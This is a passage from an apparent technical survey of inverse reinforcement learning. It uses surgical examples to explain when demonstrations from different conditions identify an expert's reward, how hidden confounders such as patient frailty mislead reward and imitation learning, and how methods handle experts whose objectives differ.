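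The equations also check the assumption that the objective is shared. Four equations of rank 3 have a solution only if the recorded policies satisfy one further relation, which here is that the log-odds of staying, added over the two sides, are the same in both conditions. The deposit surgeon passes because the log-odds of 69% and 31% cancel out. If the recordings from condition 2 showed 69% on both sides, no single reward could explain both them and the even split in condition 1. Surgeons with different rewards can still pass by coincidence, but larger problems have more such relations. Rolland and colleagues drew random dynamics with 18 situations and 5 actions, which gives 90 equations. The rank was 35 in all 100 draws, as identification requires, so 55 relations could be checked.

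A difference in discounting can identify the reward, just as a difference in dynamics can. Rolland and colleagues prove that, under unchanged dynamics, demonstrations with two different discount factors identify the reward if and only if the pairwise differences between the actions' transition matrices together have rank |S| − 1. Condition 1 of the example meets this requirement, so adding demonstrations from a second surgeon who cared less about later moments would identify the reward without any scar tissue. However, somebody would have to know both surgeons' discount factors.

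### What a new case mix can and cannot show

Suppose instead that both conditions have the dynamics of condition 1 and differ only in the side on which the operation starts. The coefficients of the "left, switch" row become 1, −0.9, −1 and 0.9. This row is ten times the "left, stay" row minus nine times the "right, stay" row, so it adds no information. The same is true of the "right, switch" row. The rank falls to 2, and the difference in value between the sides can again be anything. The indifferent and deposit surgeons behave alike from either starting side, and adding more starting positions would not distinguish them.

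A new case mix can still show behaviour in situations that the earlier patients never reached. If the day clinic's patients never bleed heavily, its archive doesn't show how its surgeon weighs the options during a heavy bleed. With *k* actions available, emergency recordings would reduce the unknowns for that situation from *k* to one.

This conflicts with the view of Ovinnikov and colleagues, who accept changes in dynamics, starting states and preferences as useful variation. Under the rank condition, changing the starting states extends coverage but doesn't reduce the shaping ambiguity. Changing preferences is worse, because the equations hold only if r is the same in both conditions. The two approaches also guard against different mistakes. An invariance penalty might remove the blue drapes from a learned reward, a problem the rank condition doesn't address. But if the dynamics never change,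 the penalty cannot distinguish the indifferent reward from the deposit reward using behaviour, because both predict the same operations from every starting point.

### Ambiguity that survives every condition

Some rewards cannot be identified even when the dynamics change. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the actions or anything else in the situation. They prove that if the situation includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. For example, a surgeon may much prefer operating on young patients, but nothing done during the operation changes a patient's age, so the preference never affects a decision.

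This is less damaging than it sounds, because a preference that no action can serve doesn't affect behaviour in a new hospital either, unless the surgeons there can choose their patients. Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask the weaker question of when every reward that fits the recorded conditions produces the right behaviour in a new one. Their answer is another rank condition, which holds exactly when recordings from the new condition would not narrow down the reward any further.

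A grid where wind pushes the agent about illustrates the difference. The agent cannot affect the wind's direction, so the reward is never identifiable. However, after four experts under different wind distributions, a fifth added nothing, and the learned reward produced optimal behaviour under new winds. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 situations, the rank was 552, far below the 799 needed for identification, but the learned reward still predicted behaviour under a much more volatile economy. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities made it fully identifiable. In all these tests the learner had the experts' exact policies, so the results confirm the algebra but do not show how well the method works with a limited set of recordings.

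### Exclusion restrictions

Economists reached a similar idea using dynamic discrete choice, the private-shock model from Kang's proof. They can seldom change the dynamics themselves, so they look for an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects the consequences of actions but does not enter the reward. For example, some of the hospital group's sites might have a blood bank. A bleed has milder consequences there, and one might assume that the surgeon's reward for each action in each situation is the same with or without a blood bank. If the variable stays fixed during an operation, each of its values acts as a condition, and the equations above apply unchanged.

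This argument assumes that the blood bank changes only the dynamics and leaves the reward the same, which may be false. A surgeon who knows that blood is available may also mind bleeding less, and then the reward has changed too. The consistency check might detect this, but with two situations and two actions it consists of only one relation.

One can also assume that the reward depends only on the situation, not on the action. Cao and colleagues show that a single expert can then be sufficient. According to Rolland and colleagues, the requirement on the dynamics is then the same as for two experts who differ only in their discounting. Condition 1 meets this requirement. But for the deposit surgeon in condition 1, the method would return the indifferent reward, because the deposit reward depends on the action and the assumption rules it out.

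### Choosing the conditions

If changes in dynamics reveal the objective, a learner might do better to choose them than to wait for them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers a learner who can impose any dynamics on an expert and then watch. The expert always takes a best action, and the reward depends only on the situation. Doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each would not change the expert's behavior, so the learner can recover neither the scale of the reward nor the constant. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as harmless, like a choice between dollars and cents. Better experiments can remove the remaining ambiguity, which they call experimental unidentifiability.

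The procedure starts with a knockout tournament. The learner pairs up the situations and lets the expert stay in one or move to the other, which reveals the better one. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, halving the field. A similar tournament finds the worst situation. For each remaining situation, the learner then offers the expert a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the expert is nearly indifferent. Those odds give the situation's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of situations to the permitted error. For 100 situations and an error of 0.01, the procedure takes about 20 experiments.

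A hospital cannot rearrange a patient's anatomy in this way, although a simulator could. Amin and Singh also treat the more realistic case where the learner must choose from a fixed list of conditions, and they prove that repeatedly picking the most informative one is close to the best strategy. In their test on 100-square mazes, where the largest reward was 10, the best of many attempts to learn from a single maze still had an error above 5 on some square. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) extended the approach to a learner who can set the expert any task. Cao and colleagues note that in both settings the learner can recover a reward of this restricted kind up to scale and an added constant.

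*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) brings the idea closer to practice. Its learner keeps a range of plausible rewards and looks for the condition in which its best compromise policy would lose the most on average across them. The expert then gives a demonstration in that condition. One test used a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. When the maze was fixed, the expert only walked to the nearest goal. By moving the obstacles, the learner located all three goals and the lava within three rounds of two demonstrations each. It did not achieve this with randomly generated mazes, some of which were impossible to solve.

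For larger problems, they adapt adversarial IRL, splitting the learned reward into one part common to all conditions and a separate shaping term for each. These correspond to the shared r and the separate V for each condition in the equations above. The next table shows how the learned rewards performed in ten unseen versions of each task. A score of 100 matches the expert and 0 matches random behaviour. All the methods had 50 demonstrations, and the ranges are standard errors.

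| Task | Chosen conditions | Random conditions | One condition | Copying the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 22 ± 0 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | −6 ± 1 |
| Cheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −14 ± 1 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 130 ± 1 |

On the robots, demonstrations from several conditions worked better than demonstrations from one, even when the conditions were chosen at random, which supports the theory. The benefit of choosing conditions carefully is less certain, since random choice did slightly better on two of the four tasks. On the swimmer, however, copying the expert's actions beat every learned reward because those actions still worked well under altered physics. There is little reason to infer an objective first when one way of acting suits all the conditions.

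A teacher who already knows the objective can also help the learner. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how such a teacher can convey the true reward with few examples, as a senior surgeon might pick instructive cases for a trainee. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. The paper proves that one environment can leave the weights ambiguous even with unlimited feedback, if its possible trajectories never vary the features in some direction that matters in other environments. Its algorithm selects the environments that together constrain the weights most, then selects examples within them. On small grid worlds, the rewards learned from these examples led to optimal behaviour in every unseen layout, whereas those learned from randomly drawn examples on the same budget did not. With demonstrations alone,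 the algorithm used 4.3 environments on average against 5.2 for random selection, so the gain came from its choice of environments and not from using more of them.

Larian and colleagues also compare kinds of feedback, and one result suggests that new dynamics may not be necessary. With unlimited data, asking which of two trajectories is better narrows down the reward more than demonstrations do, because the two trajectories may start in different situations. Shaping adds the potential of the starting situation to a trajectory's total, and this term cancels in the comparison only when both trajectories start in the same situation. A surgeon who said whether an operation begun on the left was better overall than one begun on the right would therefore supply information that no recording on the same tissue contains. With only five questions, however, demonstrations were more informative.

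### Moving a reward to a new condition

Often there is only one recorded condition and the aim is to act well in another. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) also studied it. The obvious method estimates the reward from the recordings and then computes a policy for the new dynamics, so a small error in the reward estimate carries over proportionally to the second step. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both conditions together, which removes the proportional error and leaves only smaller ones. They report that tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agree with the theory. The joint method needs recordings that cover the situations the new policy would lead to, so a broad mix of cases helps even though it can't resolve the ambiguity about the objective.

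Neither method recovers the expert's actual reward from one condition. Hao and colleagues select one of the many possible rewards by fixing in advance each situation's average reward under a reference policy, which generalizes the anchor action. If staying is anchored at zero, the method would predict that the deposit surgeon splits evenly under scar tissue, but the surgeon stays on the left 69% of the time. A more precise estimate would not correct this error and would make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

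Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, accept that demonstrations may be available from only one condition. They observe that some existing methods pick any reward that fits, which is optimistic, while others prepare for the worst one, which may be too cautious. Others average over the rewards that fit, but the most popular weighting favours some expert policies over others in advance. They keep the averaging but propose a weighting, over a bounded set of rewards, that removes this bias. It is then enough to compute a policy for the average reward. This is a sensible way to choose a policy when the reward is unknown, but it adds no evidence about what the expert wanted.

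### What the theorems take for granted

The learner must know the dynamics of each condition. If it estimates them from recordings, random errors make two identical conditions look slightly different, and the estimated matrix may then pass the rank test when the true one would fail. Rolland and colleagues give a safer test, in which a measure of how far the matrix is from failing must exceed a threshold proportional to the estimation error. Passing the exact test may not be enough either. If scar tissue blocked 5% of attempts to switch instead of 50%, the rank would still be 3, but the deposit surgeon would stay on the left 51% of the time instead of 69%, and telling that from an even split would take thousands of recorded choices. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that nearly dependent equations amplify errors in the estimated policies.

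The surgeon must know the dynamics too. A surgeon who hasn't yet noticed that scar tissue blocks half the attempts will keep switching as before, and anyone using the equations will mistake the unchanged behaviour for indifference.

Both experts must also share exactly the same reward and choose according to the assumed model, which specifies how random their choices are and how they discount the future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies experts who do not discount exponentially. Rolland and colleagues concede that people don't follow the idealised model, though they prove that their results hold for a wider family of choice rules. Under all of these rules, the choice still depends only on the recorded situation. If the surgeon also responds to stiffness that the camera cannot show, the estimated policy and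 dynamics may both be wrong, and the reward calculated from them will then differ from the one the experts share.

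## The case that hidden information must be dealt with first

Suppose surgeons choose between keyhole and open surgery, and their archive doesn't record which patients are frail. A day-clinic surgeon and an emergency surgeon both choose keyhole surgery for 88.1% of their frail patients and 26.9% of the others. If the choice has no later consequences to plan for, the maximum-entropy model sets the log-odds of keyhole surgery equal to its advantage in reward over open surgery. That advantage is 2 for frail patients and −1 for the others for both surgeons, so they share an objective and differ only in the proportion of their patients who are frail. The table adds a visiting surgeon, who has a different objective.

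| Surgeon | Share of frail patients | Keyhole rate, frail | Keyhole rate, others | Overall keyhole rate | Advantage inferred without frailty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day clinic | 20% | 88.1% | 26.9% | 39.1% | −0.44 |
| Emergency | 80% | 88.1% | 26.9% | 75.9% | 1.15 |
| Visiting | 50% | 60.0% | 18.2% | 39.1% | −0.44 |

A learner who cannot see frailty has only the last two columns. From these, it would infer that the day-clinic surgeon mildly prefers open surgery and the emergency surgeon clearly prefers keyhole surgery, even though they share one objective. The visiting surgeon is less keen on keyhole surgery than the day-clinic surgeon for every kind of patient, but the two look identical to the learner. With the day clinic's patients, the visiting surgeon would choose keyhole surgery only 26.6% of the time. A latent variable can therefore make a shared objective look like two, or make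 different objectives look the same. Further recordings would only make the learner more confident in the misleading percentages.

The methods described so far do not catch either mistake. An invariance penalty would shrink a feature that both surgeons care about, because of the gap between 39.1% and 75.9%. The consistency check on the reward equations would reject a shared reward for the two surgeons who have one, and accept one for the day-clinic and visiting surgeons, who don't. These errors are the argument for working out what the recordings omit before comparing anyone's objectives.

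### The highway example

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly IRL can fail when the expert sees more than the learner. In their example, a drone films a highway from above and records Z, a summary of the speed and position of the surrounding cars, but not a car horn, U₁, or the wind, U₂. The horn and the wind are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Z is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The expert driver accelerates when the horn sounds. The reward is 1 if the action matches the horn and 0 otherwise, so the expert always earns 1.

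In the demonstrations, every combination of Z and action has an expected reward of 1, so a reward function that depends only on Z and the action must be constant. Ordinary IRL then has nothing to optimise and produces a policy that earns 0.5. Because Z is statistically independent of the horn, every policy that uses only Z earns 0.5, and a better algorithm would not change this.

IRL does better than the expert in a version of the example without hidden variables, where the reward depends only on Z and the action. The expert accelerates at random and earns 0.5. Given a suitable family of possible reward functions, IRL finds the policy that earns 1. So the failure comes from the mismatch in information, not from IRL itself.

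### The backdoor criterion

When can a learner match an expert who has extra information? For a single decision, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a complete answer. It takes four steps:

1. Draw a causal diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, including the latent variables.
2. Choose a set of recorded variables that the learner will also see when it acts.
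3. Delete every arrow that leaves the action. Any path that still connects the action to the reward is a backdoor path, which reflects common causes and not the action's effect.
4. Check that the chosen variables block every remaining path. They block a path if one of them lies on it and is not a collider there. A collider also blocks a path, provided the set contains neither the collider nor anything it affects.

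If the set passes, the learner should choose each action as often as the expert did in recordings with the same values of those variables. Anything else that influenced the expert's choice is then related to the reward only through the action, so drawing actions at random with the same probabilities earns the same average reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation is guaranteed to succeed under a diagram if and only if such a set exists.

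In the frailty example, frailty affects both the surgeon's choice and how well the operation goes. This leaves the path action ← frailty → reward, and no recorded variable blocks it, so the surgeon's performance is not imitable. If an anaesthetist records a frailty score and the surgeon relies only on that score, the path becomes action ← score ← frailty → reward, and the score blocks it. The learner can then match the surgeon without seeing frailty. It could also do so if frailty affected the surgeon's choice but not the reward.

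Using every recorded variable can make a learner perform worse. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a simulated ant that has to find its way through a maze. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, but the learner has only a compass, whose reading depends on both the ant's orientation and a hidden wind. The compass is therefore a collider. Because the wind also affects how hard it is to reach the goal, using the compass opens a path between action and reward. A learner might notice that the expert turns right when the compass points east, copy this, and walk into a wall when the wind changes.

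When the diagram alone rules out imitation, the recorded probabilities can sometimes show that it is still possible. In one example by Zhang and colleagues, the probabilities show that always taking the same action earns a reward of 0.82, the same as the expert. More generally, they look for a recorded surrogate for the reward, chosen so that a policy that reproduces the surrogate's distribution also reproduces the reward's.

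### From copying to inverse reinforcement learning

An operation involves many decisions, and a learner that takes over will make the later ones too. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021) therefore check the actions one at a time. Before checking an action, they redraw the diagram so that each later action depends only on the variables the learner will use for it, since the learner's later choices cannot respond to frailty even if the expert's do. An action passes if it has no effect on the reward in the new diagram, or if the variables chosen for it block all the backdoor paths.

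Copying in this way can equal the expert but never do better. Ruan and colleagues combine the criterion with IRL so that prior knowledge of the reward can improve on an imperfect expert. They consider every causal model M that fits both the diagram and the recordings, and choose the policy with the best worst case:

ν* = min over π of max over M of ( E_M[Y] − E_M[Y | do(π)] ).

Y is the latent reward, and do(π) means replacing the expert's policy with π. If ν* is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the expert whichever of these models is true.

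Nobody can search all those models directly. But Ruan and colleagues prove that if the chosen variables pass the sequential criterion and none of them is superfluous, a policy's expected reward depends only on how often it produces each combination of actions and variables. Existing IRL algorithms can then run on the chosen variables without further changes. The condition about superfluous variables matters because, in one of their diagrams, an extra variable does no harm to copying but makes it impossible to calculate the expected reward of other policies.

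All of this requires the learner to know the causal diagram beforehand, including where latent common causes may lie. For causal IRL, the learner also needs a family of functions that contains the relevant reward. Recordings generally cannot confirm the diagram, so someone at the hospital would have to say whether surgeons respond to anything unrecorded that also affects the outcome, and this is often what is in doubt. The guarantee also covers only performance. A learner can earn as much reward as the surgeon without finding out what the surgeon values, which is not enough for a hospital that wants to know whether its surgeons share an objective.

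### Inferring the latent variable from history

A learner may be able to work out what it cannot see. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose sensors miss a stop sign. If all the other cars slow down, the car can infer that it should slow down too. In surgery, a learner can tell that tissue is fragile once it starts to tear.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study latent variables that stay fixed for a whole episode, such as one operation. The policy may use everything that has happened so far. For a latent context c, the evidence in an expert's recording is

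p(c | history) ∝ p(c) × ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, c) × π_E(aₜ | sₜ, c),

where π_E is the expert's policy. The last factor belongs there because the expert knows c. Quick dissection by a surgeon who has felt the tissue is evidence that the tissue is robust. When the learner operates, it has to drop that factor, since its own choices provide no evidence about tissue that it has never felt.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what happens when hidden information is not dealt with first. In surgical terms, one of five techniques suits the patient, and only the expert knows which. The expert chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The right technique gives a good sign with probability 3/4, and each wrong technique does so with probability 1/4. The learner tries a technique at random and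 gets two bad signs in a row.

| Probability that the first technique is right | Before starting | After one bad sign | After two bad signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner counts its own actions as evidence | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Learner uses only the patient's responses | 20% | 8% | 3% |

The first learner becomes more confident with each failure, because it treats its own repeated choices as if an expert had made them. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. They simulated a similar five-option problem for 2,000 steps. Learners trained only on recordings sometimes matched the expert and sometimes repeated their first choice forever, depending on small changes in the noise. Learners trained by acting in the environment matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. In tests with simulated robots, access to history made the recording-only learners perform worse.

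The theorem behind these results requires that the history eventually reveal the latent variable and that the learner be able to recover from its early mistakes. The second condition is plausible in a simulator but may not hold in surgery, where a mistake such as cutting an artery can't be undone.

In Vuorio and colleagues' method, the learner explores the environment with its own policy and trains a model to infer the latent variable from how the environment responds. It then uses this model to fill in the missing variable in the expert's recordings. This avoids asking the expert for further advice or using adversarial IRL, which can be unstable. Vuorio and colleagues also prove that the recordings alone can suffice if there are infinitely many, each is infinitely long, and in each one the variable stays fixed and the expert tries every action in every state infinitely often. Operations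 are short and most patients have only one, so the theorem is of little help here.

Filling in the missing variable would also help with comparing objectives. If frailty were included in the data, the day-clinic and emergency surgeons would show the same two keyhole rates. But the surgeons choose between keyhole and open surgery before the operation, when there is no history from which to infer frailty.

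Some influences are hidden from the expert as well as the learner. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a 2026 thesis, separates these from hidden variables that the expert can observe. A learner should try to infer what the expert knew but filter out what merely disturbed the expert's actions. Swamy describes a quadcopter pilot who tries to fly straight but swerves because of a persistent wind. A learner that copies the recordings learns to swerve. The remedy is to use an earlier state as an instrument, a source of variation in the present state that is independent of the later disturbance. The learner predicts both the present state and the action from the earlier state, then learns the relation between the two predictions. This works if the disturbance does not last long enough to affect the earlier state as well.

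### Bounding the effect of what is missing

If the latent variable cannot be inferred, one can still ask how much damage it could do. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, derive bounds for rewards between 0 and 1. Let r̃(s, a) be the average reward when the expert chose action a in state s, and let P(a | s) be how often the expert chose it. The average reward if everyone in state s received that action lies between

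r̃(s, a) P(a | s) and r̃(s, a) P(a | s) + 1 − P(a | s).

The lower bound assumes that everyone who received something else would have scored 0 under this action, and the upper bound that they would have scored 1. Suppose every operation at the day clinic went perfectly. The average score could then be anywhere from 0.391 to 1 if all the patients were given keyhole surgery, and from 0.609 to 1 if they were all given open surgery. In the worst case, each patient received the only operation that would have worked, so a learner who cannot see what the surgeon saw can score at most 0.609, while the surgeon scores 1.

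Ruan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If hidden variables confound both the reward and the dynamics, then whatever policy the learner chooses, it does worse than the expert under some model that fits the recordings. When they confound only one of the two, two new algorithms search for the policy with the best worst-case result relative to the expert. If that policy has no worst-case shortfall, the learner is sure to match the expert. The algorithms don't need a detailed causal diagram, but someone must still know whether the reward or the dynamics is free of confounding. They also rely on the hidden influences being drawn afresh at each step. Frailty lasts for the whole operation, so it fits the model of Swamy and colleagues better than this one.

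A simpler bound applies to comparisons between surgeons. If a latent variable fully explains the gap between one surgeon's keyhole rate of 39.1% and another's of 75.9%, its distribution must differ between their patients by at least 36.8 percentage points. This holds however strongly the surgeons respond to the variable, because the probability of a choice can differ by at most 100 percentage points between kinds of patient. If an audit found that 20% of one surgeon's patients and 30% of the other's were frail, frailty alone could not explain the gap. The bound cannot rule out false agreement, though, since surgeons with equal rates may still have different objectives.

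### How much missing information would explain apparent errors

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, who make up 25% of the total, and treatment B for everyone else. If the data omit blood pressure, then under ordinary IRL, B appears better and the doctors appear to be wrong a quarter of the time. If one trusts the doctors more than the data, it is just as plausible that they chose well using unrecorded information.

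Benac and colleagues look for the smallest change that would make the recorded actions appear close to optimal. For a recorded state x, the reward in episode n is

r(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ,

where r is common to all episodes and κ measures how close x is to a reference point μₖ. The coefficients z belong to that episode alone. The method first fits r without them, as in ordinary IRL. It then freezes r and finds small coefficients that explain the remaining choices. Their average total size measures how much relevant information may be missing. The learner needs no causal diagram, but it has to assume that the experts are nearly optimal.

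The researchers tested the method on simulated navigation, a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, and real records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. In the first two, they knew what information was missing because they had removed it. The table shows how often the fitted policy agrees with the expert's actions. For navigation, it counts only the places where the hidden information matters.

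| Task | Information available | Agreement, ordinary IRL | Agreement with added coefficients | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden variable, one decision | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden variable, two decisions | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two hidden variables | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | All but one weak predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
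| Chemotherapy | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The last column supports the method. The size hardly changes when one hidden variable governs two decisions instead of one, but it more than doubles with two hidden variables. In intensive care, adding weak predictors makes almost no difference, while adding all the recorded variables cuts the size by more than half. The gains in agreement are less informative because the method fits each episode's coefficients to the same actions they are then used to explain. Benac and colleagues also warn that the reference points become hard to learn with many variables.

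The coefficients are hard to interpret in a comparison between surgeons because they change the reward of a single episode, as a surgeon's personal preferences would. The method assumes a shared reward and attributes every deviation from it to missing information. A hospital could check whether the coefficients vary across each surgeon's patients, which would suggest hidden patient information, or stay much the same, which would suggest personal preferences. This check could mislead if one surgeon's patients were nearly all frail.

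### Larger tasks and new hospitals

The backdoor criterion is hard to apply to long tasks because the number of variables to check grows with every step. Tagor and colleagues assume that no causal influence, hidden or recorded, spans more than a fixed number of steps, and that the local causal structure stays the same throughout. They can then solve the problem once for a short stretch and reuse the solution throughout the task. They use the resulting variables in two existing IRL-based algorithms, SQIL and IQ-Learn.

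The causal versions of these algorithms averaged 91.4% and 89.7% of the expert's success rate on simulated tasks with hidden confounders, while the versions without the causal adjustment averaged 0.1% and 1.3%. An earlier causal method that copies actions achieved 73.8%, but did much worse on long tasks because small errors accumulated. The ant maze does not satisfy the strict condition for imitation because the learner never sees the ant's orientation, but the remaining variables contain enough information to navigate.

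These results show that the choice of variables can decide whether imitation works. But Tagor and colleagues built the confounding into the tasks and gave the learner the causal structure, so the tests don't show how well it would do if that structure were wrong. The assumption about short-range influence suits physical disturbances such as gusts of wind. A patient's frailty would violate it, because frailty can affect both the first and last steps of an operation.

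Moving to a new hospital adds a difficulty, because the hidden variable may have a different distribution there. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines data from several sources to learn a policy for a new setting. A diagram marks the mechanisms that may differ between each source and the target, and each source supplies the parts that carry over. To deal with the confounding, the method uses instruments, proxies of the hidden variable, and negative controls. A negative control can reveal confounding because it is a variable that the action could not have affected, or one that could not have affected the outcome.

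A proxy for frailty can make it possible to recover how often surgeons choose keyhole surgery for frail patients and for others. Suppose the day clinic records a walking test that 90% of frail patients and 10% of the others fail. If 20% of patients are frail, 26% fail the test. Surgeons choose keyhole surgery for 69.3% of those who fail and 28.6% of those who pass. If the test's error rates are known, these figures can be used to calculate the share of frail patients and the original keyhole rates, which are 88.1% for frail patients and 26.9% for the others. This works only if surgeons respond to frailty itself and not to the test result.

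Liao and colleagues use a more general version of this reasoning, with equations relating the proxies to the outcome instead of known error rates. For simple one-step problems, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. For longer tasks, they assume linear models and normally distributed noise. In both cases, the proxies must carry enough information about the hidden variable. Their method needs recorded rewards, so it doesn't infer an objective, but it could supply the dynamics that the reward equations need and that otherwise have to come from confounded recordings.

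### When a latent variable is harmless

Whether the invariance that Ovinnikov and colleagues assume survives depends on what the latent variable C in their causal graph affects. In condition E, the probability of the optimality label, given only what the recording shows, is

P(O | s, a, E) = Σ_c P(O | s, a, c) P(c | s, a, E).

If C only shifts which recorded situations arise, P(O | s, a, c) is the same for every c, and the probability doesn't depend on E. For example, a clinic might see more patients with inflamed gallbladders because of an unrecorded referral policy. This doesn't make the probability depend on E, as long as the recording shows the inflammation.

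If C is also part of the objective, as frailty is, the average chance of the label depends on the mix of patients. Shifting rewards so that the better option gets zero for each kind of patient gives a keyhole operation a 100% chance of the label for a frail patient and a 37% chance for anyone else. If surgeons assigned keyhole operations without regard to frailty, the average would be 49% at the day clinic and 87% in the emergency department. No reward function of the recorded variables can give both figures, even though the surgeons share an objective. The learner would have to recover C or find a good proxy for it before looking for invariance.

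*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar contrast for imitation. In its setting, the recordings omit the context, but the learner can see the context when it acts and can practise in the real environment without seeing rewards. The contexts may occur in different proportions from those in the recordings, but every context the learner meets must also occur in the recordings. If the reward does not depend on the context, any deterministic policy that reproduces the expert's overall frequencies of states and actions is optimal.

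If the reward depends on the context but the dynamics don't, imitation can fail completely. Suppose a surgeon always gives frail patients one type of surgery and all other patients another, and 39.1% of patients get keyhole surgery while the rest get open surgery. The frail patients could be the 39.1% who get keyhole surgery or the 60.9% who get open surgery. A learner who doesn't know what share of patients are frail can't tell which policy the surgeon follows, and choosing the wrong one would give every future patient the wrong operation.

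A latent variable that affects only the dynamics is less dangerous for imitation, because the patient's response helps reveal it. But it can still distort the calculated reward, as unrecorded stiffness does. If a surgeon dissects quickly only on tissue that feels robust, quick dissection will look safe for every patient, and the learner will wrongly infer a dislike of speed from the surgeon's caution with fragile tissue.

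## The case that experts do not share one objective

Even if the archive recorded frailty and everything else surgeons respond to, two surgeons might still treat identical patients differently because one cares more about avoiding a bleed. A separate line of research aims to learn such differences by giving experts reward functions that are wholly or partly their own. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, argue that the usual assumption of a single reward function is hard to meet in practice. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, cite a finding that airline pilots fly the same prescribed plan so differently that it is more practical to learn from one recording and discard the rest.

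### Two surgeons and a blood vessel

Suppose two surgeons repair hernias close to a large blood vessel. In each operation, they choose whether to finish the repair that day or leave part for later, and whether to keep a wide margin from the vessel or work close to it. Any combination is possible, and neither choice affects the other. Both surgeons give finishing a weight of 2, but the cautious surgeon gives a wide margin a weight of 3 and the bolder surgeon gives it 1. Under the maximum-entropy model, both finish 88% of their repairs, but the cautious surgeon keeps a wide margin 95% of the time and the bolder one 73%.

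If the hospital pools equal numbers of recordings from the two surgeons, the wide-margin rate is 84%, which corresponds to a weight of 1.67. This weight describes neither surgeon, though it does show that the margin matters.

An invariance penalty can do worse. Let the learned reward give finishing a weight of *a* and a wide margin a weight of *u*. Write pₑ for surgeon *e*'s wide-margin rate and σ(x) for 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the probability of a choice with weight *x*. The penalty squares the rate at which the fit changes with the multiplier *w*, at w = 1. For surgeon *e*, this rate is

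a(0.881 − σ(a)) + u(pₑ − σ(u)).

The penalty is zero only if this expression is zero for both surgeons. Subtracting one surgeon's expression from the other's leaves u(0.953 − 0.731) = 0, so *u* must be zero, while *a* can stay at 2. A strictly enforced penalty therefore removes the safety margin from the objective, although both surgeons value it. A policy trained on that objective would work close to the vessel half the time, more often than even the bolder surgeon does. A weaker penalty would keep some of the weight on the safety margin.

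Another option is to learn one common reward plus a correction for each surgeon, keeping the squared corrections as small as possible. The table compares the three results, assuming enough recordings to fit the corrections exactly.

| Method | Weight on finishing | Weight on a wide margin | Wide-margin rate, cautious | Wide-margin rate, bolder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 2 | 3 and 1 | 95% | 73% |
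| Pooling | 2 | 1.67 | 84% | 84% |
| Strict invariance | 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Shared plus individual | 2 | 2, corrected by +1 and −1 | 95% | 73% |

### One reward function for each group

The simplest way to allow for different aims is to group the recordings and learn a reward function for each group. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) do this in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* without knowing who made which recording. They contrast their approach with much of the earlier work on multiple experts, which assumed that all experts shared a reward function and differed only in reliability.

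Their algorithm alternates between two steps. Given a current guess at each group's reward weights θⱼ and its share of the recordings ρⱼ, it computes the probability that recording *i* belongs to group *j*:

zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, θⱼ) / Zᵢ,

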